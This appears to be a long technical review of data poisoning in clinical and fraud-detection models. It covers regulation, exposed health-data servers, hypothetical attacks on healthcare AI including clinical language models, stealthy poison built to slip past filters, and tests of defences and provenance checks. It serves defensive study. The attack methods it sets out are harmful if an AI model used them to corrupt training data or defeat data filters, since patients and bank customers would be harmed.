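In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified changes authorised in advance, then make them without a new application as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's 2025 guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assess the benefits and risks.

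The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those released by staff. Makers can choose whether to submit such a plan, and a locked device doesn't need one, although Abtahi and colleagues write that the FDA's approach "requires" them. They also argue that the US rules focus on performance drift and don't do enough to address attacks. The plans apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover bank fraud detectors or clinical software that isn't legally a device.

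The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning more directly. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, sets two relevant duties for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A sepsis score that changes treatment and then learns from the result seems to create this kind of feedback loop. Paragraph 5 requires security measures to include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

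The article prescribes no test or maximum error. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. It is unclear whether paragraph 5 covers attacks by insiders. The paragraph begins with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", which may not describe a nurse or coder who is allowed to edit the records, and its later sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify the attacker.

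The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for certain listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for that article.

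Medical devices belong to the second group, for now. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry asked for AI rules to be set within medical-device law and didn't get them. But the European Commission has separately proposed revising that law, and the law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the revision to become the main forum for deciding how the two sets of rules fit together. Article 15 may therefore never apply directly to many clinical tools.

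The EU's explicit rule on poisoning will not apply to most bank fraud detectors either. Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains that systems mainly meant to detect fraud do not count as high-risk, and that money-laundering detectors are ordinarily exempt unless the bank also intends to use them to judge creditworthiness. The rule therefore covers clinical tools, most of which don't learn at all, but leaves out the models that learn most often from outsiders' data. Banks still have to follow other cybersecurity rules.

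### How planned updates slow an attacker

Many attacks on a learning detector must span several model updates, because each successful step makes the next one possible. Suppose a thief wants to raise the largest transfer a detector accepts from €500 to €2,000, and each update raises that limit by 20%. The thief needs eight updates, which take eight days with nightly retraining and two years with quarterly retraining.

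The longer wait also makes each step riskier for the thief. More cardholders read their statements and more patients return with the disease that a tool missed, so the operator can correct those labels before training. If the operator must also approve the new version, staff can compare it with the previous one before it affects any customer or patient.

A plan that names the permitted data sources also stops a developer from quietly adding an unvetted one. Outsiders may learn from the plan when the next update is due, but this probably adds little risk. In the bank simulation, attackers who knew the schedule and the detector's features did no better overall than those who didn't.

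Slower updates don't by themselves reduce how far an attacker can eventually move the model. In the running-average example, the long-run shift was €38 at either learning rate. A backdoor may need only one update, since the attacker can collect all the poisoned samples in advance. Frauds that nobody reports stay mislabelled however long the bank waits. A bank that retrained quarterly would also miss new schemes for months, which could cost it more than poisoning does. The case for slow, reviewed updates is stronger in hospitals, where patients and treatments usually change more gradually than fraud does.

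### Health-data servers open to the internet

Outsiders might be able to add data to a clinical training stream if they could reach a hospital's records over the internet. In October 2025, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues searched for healthcare servers reachable this way (*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, July 2026). They looked for three protocols: DICOM, which carries medical images; HL7, which carries messages that create or change patient records; and FHIR, a newer web-based standard for exchanging health data.

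For poisoning, the important question is whether an outsider can write to these servers. The researchers tested mainly whether an outsider could read from them:

| Protocol | Services found | Read access without a password | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM | 9,141 | 1,780, tested | Not tested; 397 systems ran software with known flaws that allow writing |
| HL7 | 917 | About 30, inferred from replies | Assumed for almost all; not tested |
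| FHIR | 1,477 | 242, tested | Not tested |

The study tested DICOM servers by requesting one patient record and checking only the status code of the reply. It asked FHIR servers how many patients they held, without requesting the records. The 242 FHIR services reported 2.1 million patients in total, although this may include duplicates and invented test patients. The FHIR count is also slightly uncertain because the paper lists only 225 services as having answered the query successfully.

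The researchers didn't try to change any data, since that could have harmed patients. They assume that outsiders could write to almost all the HL7 services because the protocol exists to send updates and only 14 services showed signs of checking the sender. That is reasonable for a badly protected protocol, but the paper counts 903 services as having authentication flaws because they showed no sign of this check, and nobody showed that they would accept a false record.

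Of the 26 operators who answered the researchers' questionnaire, 13 volunteered that their server was a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. Operators of decoys may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all the servers may be lower than half. The researchers' own honeypot received 3,425 DICOM requests in nine months but none over HL7 or FHIR, so there was no sign of people searching the internet for the protocol that is easiest to write to.

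To poison a model this way, an attacker would have to find a real hospital's server, get it to accept a false record, and keep staff from correcting that record. A developer would then have to use the record for training. The study measured none of these steps, but it does show that some hospitals can't rely on their network to keep outsiders away from clinical data.

### Eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare

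Abtahi and colleagues describe eight scenarios for what attackers might do with access to clinical data. The scenarios, none of which is a documented incident, cover radiology, clinical language models, operating-room schedules, shared pathology models, automated note-taking, organ transplants, crisis triage and purchased foundation models. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Farhad Abtahi says they are meant to help prevent attacks and do not suggest that any are taking place.

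The paper gives each scenario a confidence rating. None is rated "high", which requires direct support from empirical studies relevant to healthcare. Five are rated "medium", based on studies in related fields, and three are rated "low". The estimated detection times, from three months to five years, come from expert judgement.

One of the low-confidence scenarios needs no break-in. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and tell doctors scripted stories. AI note-taking software writes the stories into the records, and the hospital later trains other models on them. The paper estimates the cost at $100 to $400 per person, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total. The scenario shows that patients can add training samples too, though a doctor's examination and test results might contradict the script. The attack also depends on the hospital retraining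 on its own notes.

The paper's most striking claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise healthcare AI, however large the dataset. This is mostly an extrapolation from general machine-learning research, including the finding about 250 documents. The paper's main references do not establish the claim with clinical data. They include studies of general language models, two attacks on general neural networks (one of them BadNets), and an attack on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The summary table shows that some of the image tests used medical datasets, but it doesn't report their results separately. A supplement lists further studies.

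Abtahi and colleagues' explanation is incomplete because it works only if no clean sample contradicts the poison. They argue that three to five training passes over 250 poisoned samples expose the model to poison 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of how much clean data there is. But those passes also expose the model to each clean sample three to five times.

Their radiology scenario doesn't clearly meet that condition. An attacker adds 250 to 300 images to a dataset of one million so that the model misses pneumonia in patients from a certain demographic group. Correctly labeled scans from that group would counteract the poisoned ones. If 10,000 of those correctly labeled scans show pneumonia, then by the earlier formula for a simple linear model, 250 poisoned scans would have only 2.4% of their intended effect. The attack would be more plausible if the poisoned images also carried an unusual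 mark, but then the attacker would have to add that mark to future patients' scans.

Other scenarios don't depend on that claim. In the clinician-feedback scenario, the attacker poisons 100 to 200 of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, or 2% to 20%. In the transplant scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of about 100,000 past records, or up to 1%. These attacks are more plausible because the attacker controls a sizeable share of a small dataset, but no one has yet shown that they work on clinical data.

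### Seven settings compared

The table ranks settings by how easily an attacker could influence a model that the operator does update, not by how much harm would follow. "Measured" means someone has measured the operating conditions behind the ranking, "simulated" means researchers have attacked a similar system in an experiment, and "reasoned" means the ranking is an inference. Nobody has measured how often poisoning succeeds in any of these settings, and neighbouring settings could easily swap ranks. A hospital that refitted a risk score every month on unchecked records would rank much higher, and a bank that randomly checked 1% of its transfers would rank lower.

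| Rank | Setting | What exposes it | What protects it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language models tuned on clinicians' feedback | The same person supplies sample and label; true labels may never arrive; small datasets | Usually only staff can contribute | Reasoned, from laboratory fine-tuning |
| 2 | Account transfers | Thieves can add payments; silence counts as "genuine"; a few transfers can dominate one customer's history | Victims notice missing money; volumes are low enough for random checks | Simulated, without separating poisoning from evasion |
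| 3 | Federated networks | A member can send harmful updates every round, and nobody else sees its data | Few parties can take part; robust aggregation stops some attacks | Simulated |
| 4 | Fraud data shared between banks | One false label can reach many models and seem to gain independent support | Members can compare reports; wrongly blocked customers complain | Reasoned |
| 5 | Card payments | Anyone with a card can add samples; false disputes create fraud labels; models retrain daily | Huge volumes; most discovered frauds come to light within ten days | Measured for volumes and label delays; reasoned for poisoning |
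| 6 | Medical imaging | Pooled scans from many sites; room for a rare trigger | Few updates; radiologists can recheck labels; a trigger must appear again later | Reasoned, from attacks on other images |
| 7 | Hospital risk scores | Late labels that the score itself can influence | Most models stay unchanged, and many updates are only recalibrations | Measured for update frequency; reasoned for poisoning |

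## Tests of robust training and data filtering

An operator that can't keep attackers' records out of its training stream can still try to limit how much those records affect the model. Data filtering removes suspicious records before training. Robust training changes how the model learns, so that a few bad records have little effect. Most methods of both kinds assume that poisoned records differ noticeably from clean ones, so attackers try to make the difference small.

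### Testing each record's effect on accuracy

The most direct way to judge a record is to train the model with and without it. Reject on negative impact (RONI), a method from research on spam filters, does this in three steps:

1. Train one model on a sample of the data, and another on the same sample plus the record in question.
2. Compare their accuracy on a validation set, ideally one that staff have checked.
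3. Discard the record if it lowers accuracy by more than a set amount.

RONI had some success with spam because a single poisoned message could contain every word in the dictionary and do visible harm. Jagielski and colleagues tried it against their regression attacks, in which each false record does only a little damage. RONI did not help consistently, and in one comparison the error was 18% higher with it than with no defence.

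The method would also be hard to use in a bank. A bank that handles 185,000 card payments a day would need 185,000 extra rounds of training each day. Jagielski and colleagues used a validation set of 50 records. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 50 random payments have only about a 10% chance of including any fraud, so they could rarely show that a new record had made the detector worse at catching it.

### Removing outliers and limiting large errors

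Other methods look for records that the model fits badly. RANSAC, a standard technique in statistics, fits a model to a small random sample and counts the records that this model predicts poorly. If there are too many, it draws another sample. Otherwise it treats the poorly predicted records as outliers.

Huber loss keeps every record but limits the influence of large errors. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a record's pull on the fitted value grows in proportion to its error *r*. Huber loss is

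- *r*²/2 if the error is at most δ
- δ|*r*| − δ²/2 if it is larger

Once an error exceeds δ, its influence on the model stops growing. If δ is 5 mg, a false warfarin dose that is 40 mg off has no more influence than one that is 5 mg off.

Jagielski and colleagues tested RANSAC and Huber loss on predictions of warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, using 1,400 records from each dataset. Their strongest attack on ridge regression raised the mean squared error on house prices 60-fold. RANSAC reduced the error to 4.66 times its level on clean data, while Huber loss more than tripled the error of the undefended poisoned model.

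Huber loss may have failed partly because the attacker also chose the features of the false records. A record's effect on a feature's weight depends on both the error and the feature's value, and Huber loss limits only the effect of the error.

### TRIM

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues developed, needs to know how many records are honest. Call that number *n*.

1. Choose *n* records at random and fit the model to them.
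2. Calculate the model's error on every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the *n* records with the smallest errors and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the typical weekly warfarin dose for one kind of patient. Four genuine records show 28, 30, 32 and 34 mg, an average of 31 mg. An attacker adds false records of 70 and 74 mg, which raises the average to 44.7 mg. The hospital sets TRIM to keep four records, and the random starting group includes both false ones.

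| Round | Records used | Average | Four closest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, 30, 70, 74 | 50.5 | 30, 32, 34, 70 |
| 2 | 30, 32, 34, 70 | 41.5 | 28, 30, 32, 34 |
| 3 | 28, 30, 32, 34 | 31.0 | 28, 30, 32, 34 |

The group no longer changes, so TRIM stops at the correct answer, even though half of its starting group was false.

If the attacker instead adds records of 36 and 37 mg, the average of all six records is 32.8 mg, so the attack does much less damage. But the four records that agree best with one another are now 32, 34, 36 and 37 mg. If TRIM selects them, it discards two real patients' records, keeps both false ones and estimates 34.75 mg, which is worse than the 32.8 mg the hospital would get with no defence.

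Jagielski and colleagues found that TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's for every model and dataset they tested, with 4% to 20% of the training data poisoned. On the warfarin data, TRIM took about 0.02 seconds, compared with almost 15 seconds for RONI. However, the researchers had designed the attacks against undefended models.

They also proved a bound on TRIM's error for ordinary least squares. Suppose the attacker adds α false records for every honest one, and TRIM finds the best-fitting group of *n* records. The model's mean squared error on some share 1 − α of the honest records is then at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's error on all the honest records. At α = 20%, that is 1.25 times the clean model's error. However, TRIM may not find the best-fitting group, and the bound doesn't cover the other 20% of honest patients. In the example with six doses, α is 50%, so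 the bound covers only two of the four real patients.

Müller and colleagues tested a variant called iTrim on the warfarin data with 2% poison. Fewer patients received unacceptable doses than without the defence.

### Poison that looks ordinary

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied attackers who accept less damage per record in return for a lower risk of detection. Their attacker chooses poison to maximise

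α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

Here α is the weight the attacker gives to damage relative to hiding, not a share of records. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about hiding. The estimated risk of detection is lowest for records with values about one standard deviation above or below a clean model's predictions, where many honest records also fall.

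The tests covered TRIM, Huber loss and SEVER. For each record, SEVER calculates the gradient, which describes how the error on that record changes as the model's parameters change. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes records whose gradients are extreme in that direction. A group of false records that all push the model the same way should therefore stand out.

The tests used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Most defences had a negative "defence gain" against the stealthiest attacks, meaning the defended model made larger errors than the undefended one. Even against the least stealthy attacks, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data. Deep neural networks gave similar results.

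A negative gain can occur even when the attack did little harm. Stealthier attacks damaged the undefended model less. Some of the loss probably came from unpoisoned records that the defence discarded, as in the second warfarin example.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which doesn't need a trusted dataset or the number of poisoned records. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects records too far outside the expected range. If poisoned records don't match the genuine ones, the estimated uncertainty grows and widens the range, so BayesClean is less likely to discard genuine records. It did better than most other defences when poisoned records exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, and about as well at lower shares.

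Those shares are far above the 0.01% to 0.04% in the bank simulation. They are more relevant to one customer's payment history or to a small set of corrections from clinicians.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

Voting doesn't require the operator to identify poison. Wang and Feizi's method trains a separate model on each period, but an operator can also split the records by a fixed rule, such as the last digits of an account number. Each record still affects at most one vote. With 101 models, an attacker who poisons no more than 30 parts of the data can't overturn a vote of 81 to 20, however they design the records.

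The bank simulation shows why it matters how the training data is divided into parts. An attacker with limited knowledge placed up to 114 false records. If the bank assigned each transfer to a part separately, the false records could reach 114 parts, and even a unanimous vote would be safe only with at least 229 models. Each model would learn from about 21 of the roughly 4,800 frauds. If the bank kept each customer's transfers together, the false records could reach at most 30 parts, one for each victim. With 101 models, each would learn from about 48 frauds, which is still few for a detector with dozens of features.

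The vote would also not protect the customer's spending profile. If all the models calculate features from the same corrupted history, they can all make the same mistake.

### Disguising honest transfers as fraud

Filters that remove training examples with large errors are badly suited to the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated. The detector has already accepted the frauds that enter the training set as legitimate, so their false labels match its predictions. A method like TRIM would keep these frauds because their errors are small.

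Their defence prepares the detector before the attack. At each retraining, the bank follows four steps:

1. It trains the detector as usual.
2. It picks recent legitimate transfers at random and changes details that a thief would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. It leaves the amount and time as they were.
3. It runs the altered transfers through the detector and keeps those that the detector accepts.
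4. It replaces the original transfers with these versions, labels them as fraud and trains the detector again.

In one example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account. The altered version has the same customer, amount and time, but goes to a Spanish account over a different connection. Some altered transfers also imitate later frauds against the same customer. The method assumes that the bank's data were clean before the attack and that the bank knows roughly how such attacks work.

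Experiment 2 varied the number of disguised transfers, up to half of the fraud examples. Increasing their share generally helped the detectors recognise stealthy frauds, although most detectors stopped improving at about 30%. Most still caught ordinary frauds, but they flagged more honest customers. For each detector, the researchers chose the share that left the fewest stealthy frauds undetected without more than doubling the false alarms. The chosen shares ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the support vector machine.

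Experiment 3 repeated the attack against the defended detectors. The table shows how average takings changed across the three attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box attacker | Grey-box attacker | White-box attacker | Average takings left, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% | €207,000 |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% | €295,000 |
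| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% | €326,000 |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% | €89,000 |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% | €247,000 |
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% | €102,000 |

Against XGBoost, attackers with limited knowledge took between nothing and €3,270 with the defence in place, compared with at least €117,000 without it. The defence performed worst with active learning. In one black-box configuration, the defended system lost €61,491, 32% more than the undefended one. The choice of victims could explain that increase.

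For fully informed attackers, the reduction ranged from 18% to 84% across strategies. As in Experiment 1, the detectors caught none of these attackers' frauds, but the defence left fewer acceptable frauds to find, and in one run against XGBoost the attacker found none.

False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, so a detector that had raised 7,400 over the two months would raise about 1,000 to 6,100 more. The researchers again didn't hold the number of false alarms equal, so some of the savings may come from flagging more transfers.

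They also chose the number of disguised transfers using frauds from Experiment 1. The defended detectors then faced the same kind of attack, which probably made the defence look better than it would against a new one. The disguised transfers imitate only thieves who log in from their own devices. Malware that redirects a payment on the customer's own device leaves the connection unchanged, so the payment would lack some of the differences the detector had learned to recognise.

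The defence worked mainly by stopping the first frauds, which left the attacker with fewer victims and added fewer false records to the training set. When a victim's first fraud went undetected, the attacker's weekly takings from that victim sometimes grew faster than they did without the defence. Paladini and colleagues therefore describe the defence as more effective in the first phase than in the poisoning phase. In a few configurations with weekly retraining, losses were up to 39% higher with the defence than without it.

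### Anomaly detection and standard adversarial training

In Experiment 4, the researchers compared their defence with two alternatives. The first was anomaly detection, which looks for unusual records without using fraud labels. One version used each record's distance from similar records, and another used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data.

Neither method gave a consistent benefit. Across the detectors, the change in the average amount stolen by attackers with limited knowledge ranged from −32% to +46%, which again probably reflects the choice of victims. Paladini and colleagues had expected no benefit, because the frauds imitated the customers' usual payments and so were not outliers.

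The second alternative was the kind of adversarial training used for images. It changes each feature slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the result with the correct label. The researchers tested it only on the neural network. Average takings rose by 13% for the black-box attacker and fell by 4% and 6% for the other two attackers. Small changes to aggregated features don't necessarily resemble any real series of payments, which may explain why the bank's own disguised transfers worked better.

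### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

*SAGE* describes a filter for clean-label poison in images. The filter starts from a small set of training examples that an expert has checked, including some found to be poisoned. In the main experiment, this set had 22 images, with two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A neural network trained on a separate dataset converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. The method then compares every unchecked image with the 22 verified ones. If *s* is the similarity to a verified image, that image gets the weight exp(τ*s*), where τ controls how much the closest matches count. The estimated probability of poison is

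total weight of the verified poisoned images ÷ total weight of all verified images

Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned examples and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. The probability that the image is poisoned is then 83%, which is above the 50% threshold, so the method removes it. If its similarity to the clean examples were 0.75, the probability would be 41% and the method would keep the image.

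The researchers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset with three attacks that need no trigger. Without a defence, two of the attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials and the third in 15% to 35%. The filter found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, after which the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Models trained with the filter were 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than the undefended ones.

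Backdoors were harder to remove. The filter lowered one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 13%, but another still succeeded 46% of the time. A competing filter, FLARE, lowered the success rates of most backdoors further, but it discarded so much data that accuracy on clean images fell to about 50%.

A bank might already have suitable poisoned examples, such as frauds that entered the training set labelled as genuine payments and came to light when cardholders disputed them. But *SAGE* tested only fixed sets of everyday images and warns that the method may perform worse on medical ones. It also did not test an attacker who varied the poisoned images, which would undermine a filter that relies on their similarity.

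### Adversarial training on a live stream

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested a defence on models that update continuously. They trained five classifiers to detect attacks in traffic from internet-connected devices, and poisoned the training stream by flipping labels or by adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. To defend the models, they made a copy of each training sample, altered it in the same way as the attack, and trained on both versions.

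The table shows accuracy in the label-flipping test. The first figure in each pair is without the defence and the second is with it.

| Classifier | No poison | 40% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94% → 6% | 94% → 6% | 6% → 6% |
| Leveraging bagging | 90% → 43% | 19% → 30% | 6% → 54% |
| Streaming random patches | 94% → 11% | 29% → 15% | 6% → 91% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94% → 94% | 94% → 6% | 6% → 70% |
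| Adaptive random forest | 94% → 12% | 84% → 8% | 6% → 6% |

Without any poisoning, the defence sharply reduced the accuracy of four of the five classifiers. It helped most when every label was false. The design probably explains this pattern, because the defence adds copies of training examples with their labels flipped. A copy's label is false if the original was correct, but correct if an attacker had already flipped the original. The paper nevertheless concludes that adversarial training is effective.

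Without a defense, several classifiers scored 94.2% accuracy and 88.8% precision by the paper's measure, exactly what a model would score by always guessing the more common class. These classifiers may have learned little about the traffic beyond which class was more common.

The defence did better against noise in some cases. With 40% of the samples altered, it raised the accuracy of leveraging bagging from 61% to 90%. But it lowered the Hoeffding tree's accuracy at every reported noise level, including zero.

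Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether drift detectors could detect poisoned samples. For leveraging bagging with 40% noise, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. In the label-flipping tests, none did. Some classifiers also set off 13 alarms on unpoisoned data, so an operator couldn't treat a drift alarm as evidence of an attack.

### Checking a medical model's answers

Alber and colleagues' screen for medical language models checks the models' answers instead of the training data. It picks out medical terms in an answer, combines them into claims such as "loperamide treats diarrhoea", and looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It flags the answer if any claim has no match.

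The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. It works however the misinformation got into the model, which is useful when the training text is too large to inspect. But the database is incomplete, so an answer about a very rare disease or a new treatment may have no match. The screen also can't check a sepsis score, because the score is a number rather than a medical claim.

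### Tests with repeated updates or informed attackers

Only two of the studies updated a model repeatedly, and in none did the attacker develop a new strategy to defeat a particular defence.

| Study | Data | Repeated updates | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Warfarin, loans, house prices | No | No |
| Müller and colleagues | Warfarin | No | No |
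| Paladini and colleagues | Bank transfers | Yes, weekly or every two weeks | White-box attacker had a copy of the defended detector but used the original strategy |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Loans, heart disease, house prices, energy use | No | No, but the poison was meant to look ordinary |
| *SAGE* | Everyday images | No | No |
| Nwokoye and colleagues | Network traffic | Yes, continuously | No, the poison was random |

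Alber and colleagues' screen checks a finished model's answers, so it doesn't fit this comparison. The certificates and the task-to-task check from the mathematical analysis cover repeated updates, but only for simple models and under assumptions that a bank's data may not meet.

Repeated updates could make a filter better or worse. An operator who later discovers a fraud can correct its label before the next retraining. But if a filter uses the current model to judge new records, an attacker who has shifted the model can influence which records the filter accepts. Kloft and Laskov's centre-and-radius detector has this weakness because each accepted sample lets the next one lie a little farther out.

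### Rare diseases, minority patients and new frauds

In the first warfarin example, TRIM discarded doses of 70 and 74 mg. It would also have discarded them if they had come from real patients who needed unusually high doses. The model would then predict about 31 mg for similar patients, and its accurate fit to the remaining data would hide the error.

Setting TRIM to remove too many records makes this more likely. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, 100 of them from patients with a rare disease, and assumes that 2% are poisoned. If none are, TRIM will still discard the 200 that fit worst, which could include all 100 from patients with the disease. The updated model will have been trained on fewer such patients, so their new records will probably fit badly too.

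The same could happen to an ethnic minority whose members respond differently to a drug, or to a hospital that treats unusually sick patients. Overall accuracy might not reveal it, because those patients are a small part of the test data. The six studies in the table don't report errors separately for rare diseases or minority patients.

In the closest measurement, from *SAGE*, the filter wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images covered all ten classes equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers chose the verified images at random without balancing the classes. Random checks could leave a hospital with no verified examples of a rare disease, and a filter might then mistake the records of patients who have it for poison. This is an inference from everyday images, but a filter that compares hospital records with verified examples in the same way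 would also lack examples of the missing disease.

In fraud detection, every fraud is a rare case. A filter that removed the worst-fitting 1% of the card payments in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data would discard 1,850 a day, which could include all of the roughly 440 daily frauds. The first reports of a new scam would be especially likely to be removed, because the old model predicts that those payments are genuine. The filter would keep stealthy frauds labelled "genuine", because they fit the model well. A bank could reduce the problem by filtering the two classes separately, but new scams would still look unusual among the known frauds.

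A trusted dataset also becomes outdated. If a bank judges new records by how they affect the model's performance on last year's verified payments, a correctly labelled example of a new scam can't improve that performance, because those payments contain nothing like it. The example may even lower performance slightly and lead the filter to reject it. A filter meant to block poison would then also keep the model from learning about genuine drift.

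Refreshing the trusted set takes work and time. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a bank would have to check about 5,000 random payments to find ten frauds. In a hospital, the true outcome may not be known for months or years. Careful inspection can also miss poisoned data. *SAGE* cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that several filters failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean set was poisoned.

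An operator could hold suspicious records for review instead of deleting them. BayesClean's design includes a middle category of records to inspect, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rejected those records in their tests. A hospital could also count how many records its filter removes from each patient group and disease. If a filter removed 2% of all records but 60% of those from patients with one rare disease, staff could check the records removed for that disease first.

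## Provenance checks, update approval and rollback

Besides filtering samples by their values, operators can check their provenance, a verifiable record of where each sample came from, who labelled it and what was done to it. They can also test each new version of a model before release and return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

### From a blood test and a bank transfer to a training set

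The table follows two invented records from their origin to a training set.

| Provenance entry | Blood test | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Analyser 12, sample barcode, patient number | Account number, login session, device |
| Time | Measured at 06:12, filed at 06:31 | Sent on 1 March at 14:03 |
| Original value | Lactate, 36 mg/dL | €480 to a new recipient |
| Transformation | Converted to 4.0 mmol/L | Divided by the customer's average of €160, giving 3.0 |
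| Label and labeller | "Sepsis", entered by coder 27 at discharge | "Genuine", applied by the 30-day rule on 31 March |
| First model trained on it | Version 8 | Nightly version of 31 March |

Without the transformation entry, nobody could tell later whether 4.0 was a correct conversion or an altered result. The labeller entry is just as useful because it shows that a coder read the patient's file before entering "sepsis", while nobody looked at the transfer. A bank that records this difference can give unchecked labels less weight or hold them back for longer.

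### How hashes and signatures expose tampering

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Finding different data that produce the same hash is practically impossible. If someone changes the blood test's label to "no sepsis", the record no longer matches its stored hash.

The hospital signs the hash with a secret key, because an intruder who could also replace the stored hash would otherwise go unnoticed. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one.

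Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, protects a whole dataset with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. For the 475,767 transfers in the bank simulation, checking one transfer against the root would take about 19 further hashes. Dahme's training program checks the root before it loads any data, and it stopped when given a poisoned label file. Operators can also publish the root in an append-only log so that their own staff can't quietly replace both the records and the root.

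These methods detect only changes made after the hash was computed. If an intruder alters the blood test result while it is still in the laboratory's system, the hospital will sign the false value.

### Systems that record provenance

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) adapted a system for authenticating news photographs and videos. Their version, VAMP, attaches a signed file called a manifest to each dataset, program and model. The manifest contains an identifier, hashes of the contents and pointers to the manifests of whatever the item was made from. For example, a fine-tuned model points to the original model, and a model can point to its training and validation data. VAMP can hash a large dataset in chunks, so a user can verify the data piece by piece during training.

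Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but report no experiment in which an attacker tried to poison a model it protected. They also assume that the computers running VAMP, its database and its signing system are secure. An attacker who controlled one of them could defeat VAMP.

A successor, *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025; unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name), relaxes part of that assumption by considering a cloud provider that might tamper with the data or the training. Its software runs each processing step inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The software hashes each step's inputs and outputs and signs a record of the step. Each record includes the hash of the previous record, so a reviewer can trace the finished model back to the raw data.

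In trials with two language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that it is secure but did not test it with poisoned data. They note that support for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, was still limited.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of training that are tied to the provenance of the data. But according to the paper, such verification is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

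### Dropping sources that harm the model

Provenance can also help to find poison before training. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, assume that an attacker controls only some sources, so false records will cluster by source. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as a sensor or a card account.
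2. Train one model on all the groups and another with one group left out.
3. Compare the two models on a trusted set of records.
4. Discard the group if the model does better without it, then move on to the next.

This is RONI applied to whole groups, whose combined effect is easier to measure than that of a single record.

In the first experiment, ten honest devices and two dishonest ones supplied artificial data with two features. The dishonest devices sent 200 false records, which lowered accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The method needed at least 120 trusted records to help at all, and with 280 it removed the poison almost perfectly. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted records were enough for a large improvement.

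The next table shows accuracy on the artificial data when each device supplied 50 records.

| Dishonest devices | All poison removed | No defence | Grouping by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 92.7% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 50.0% |
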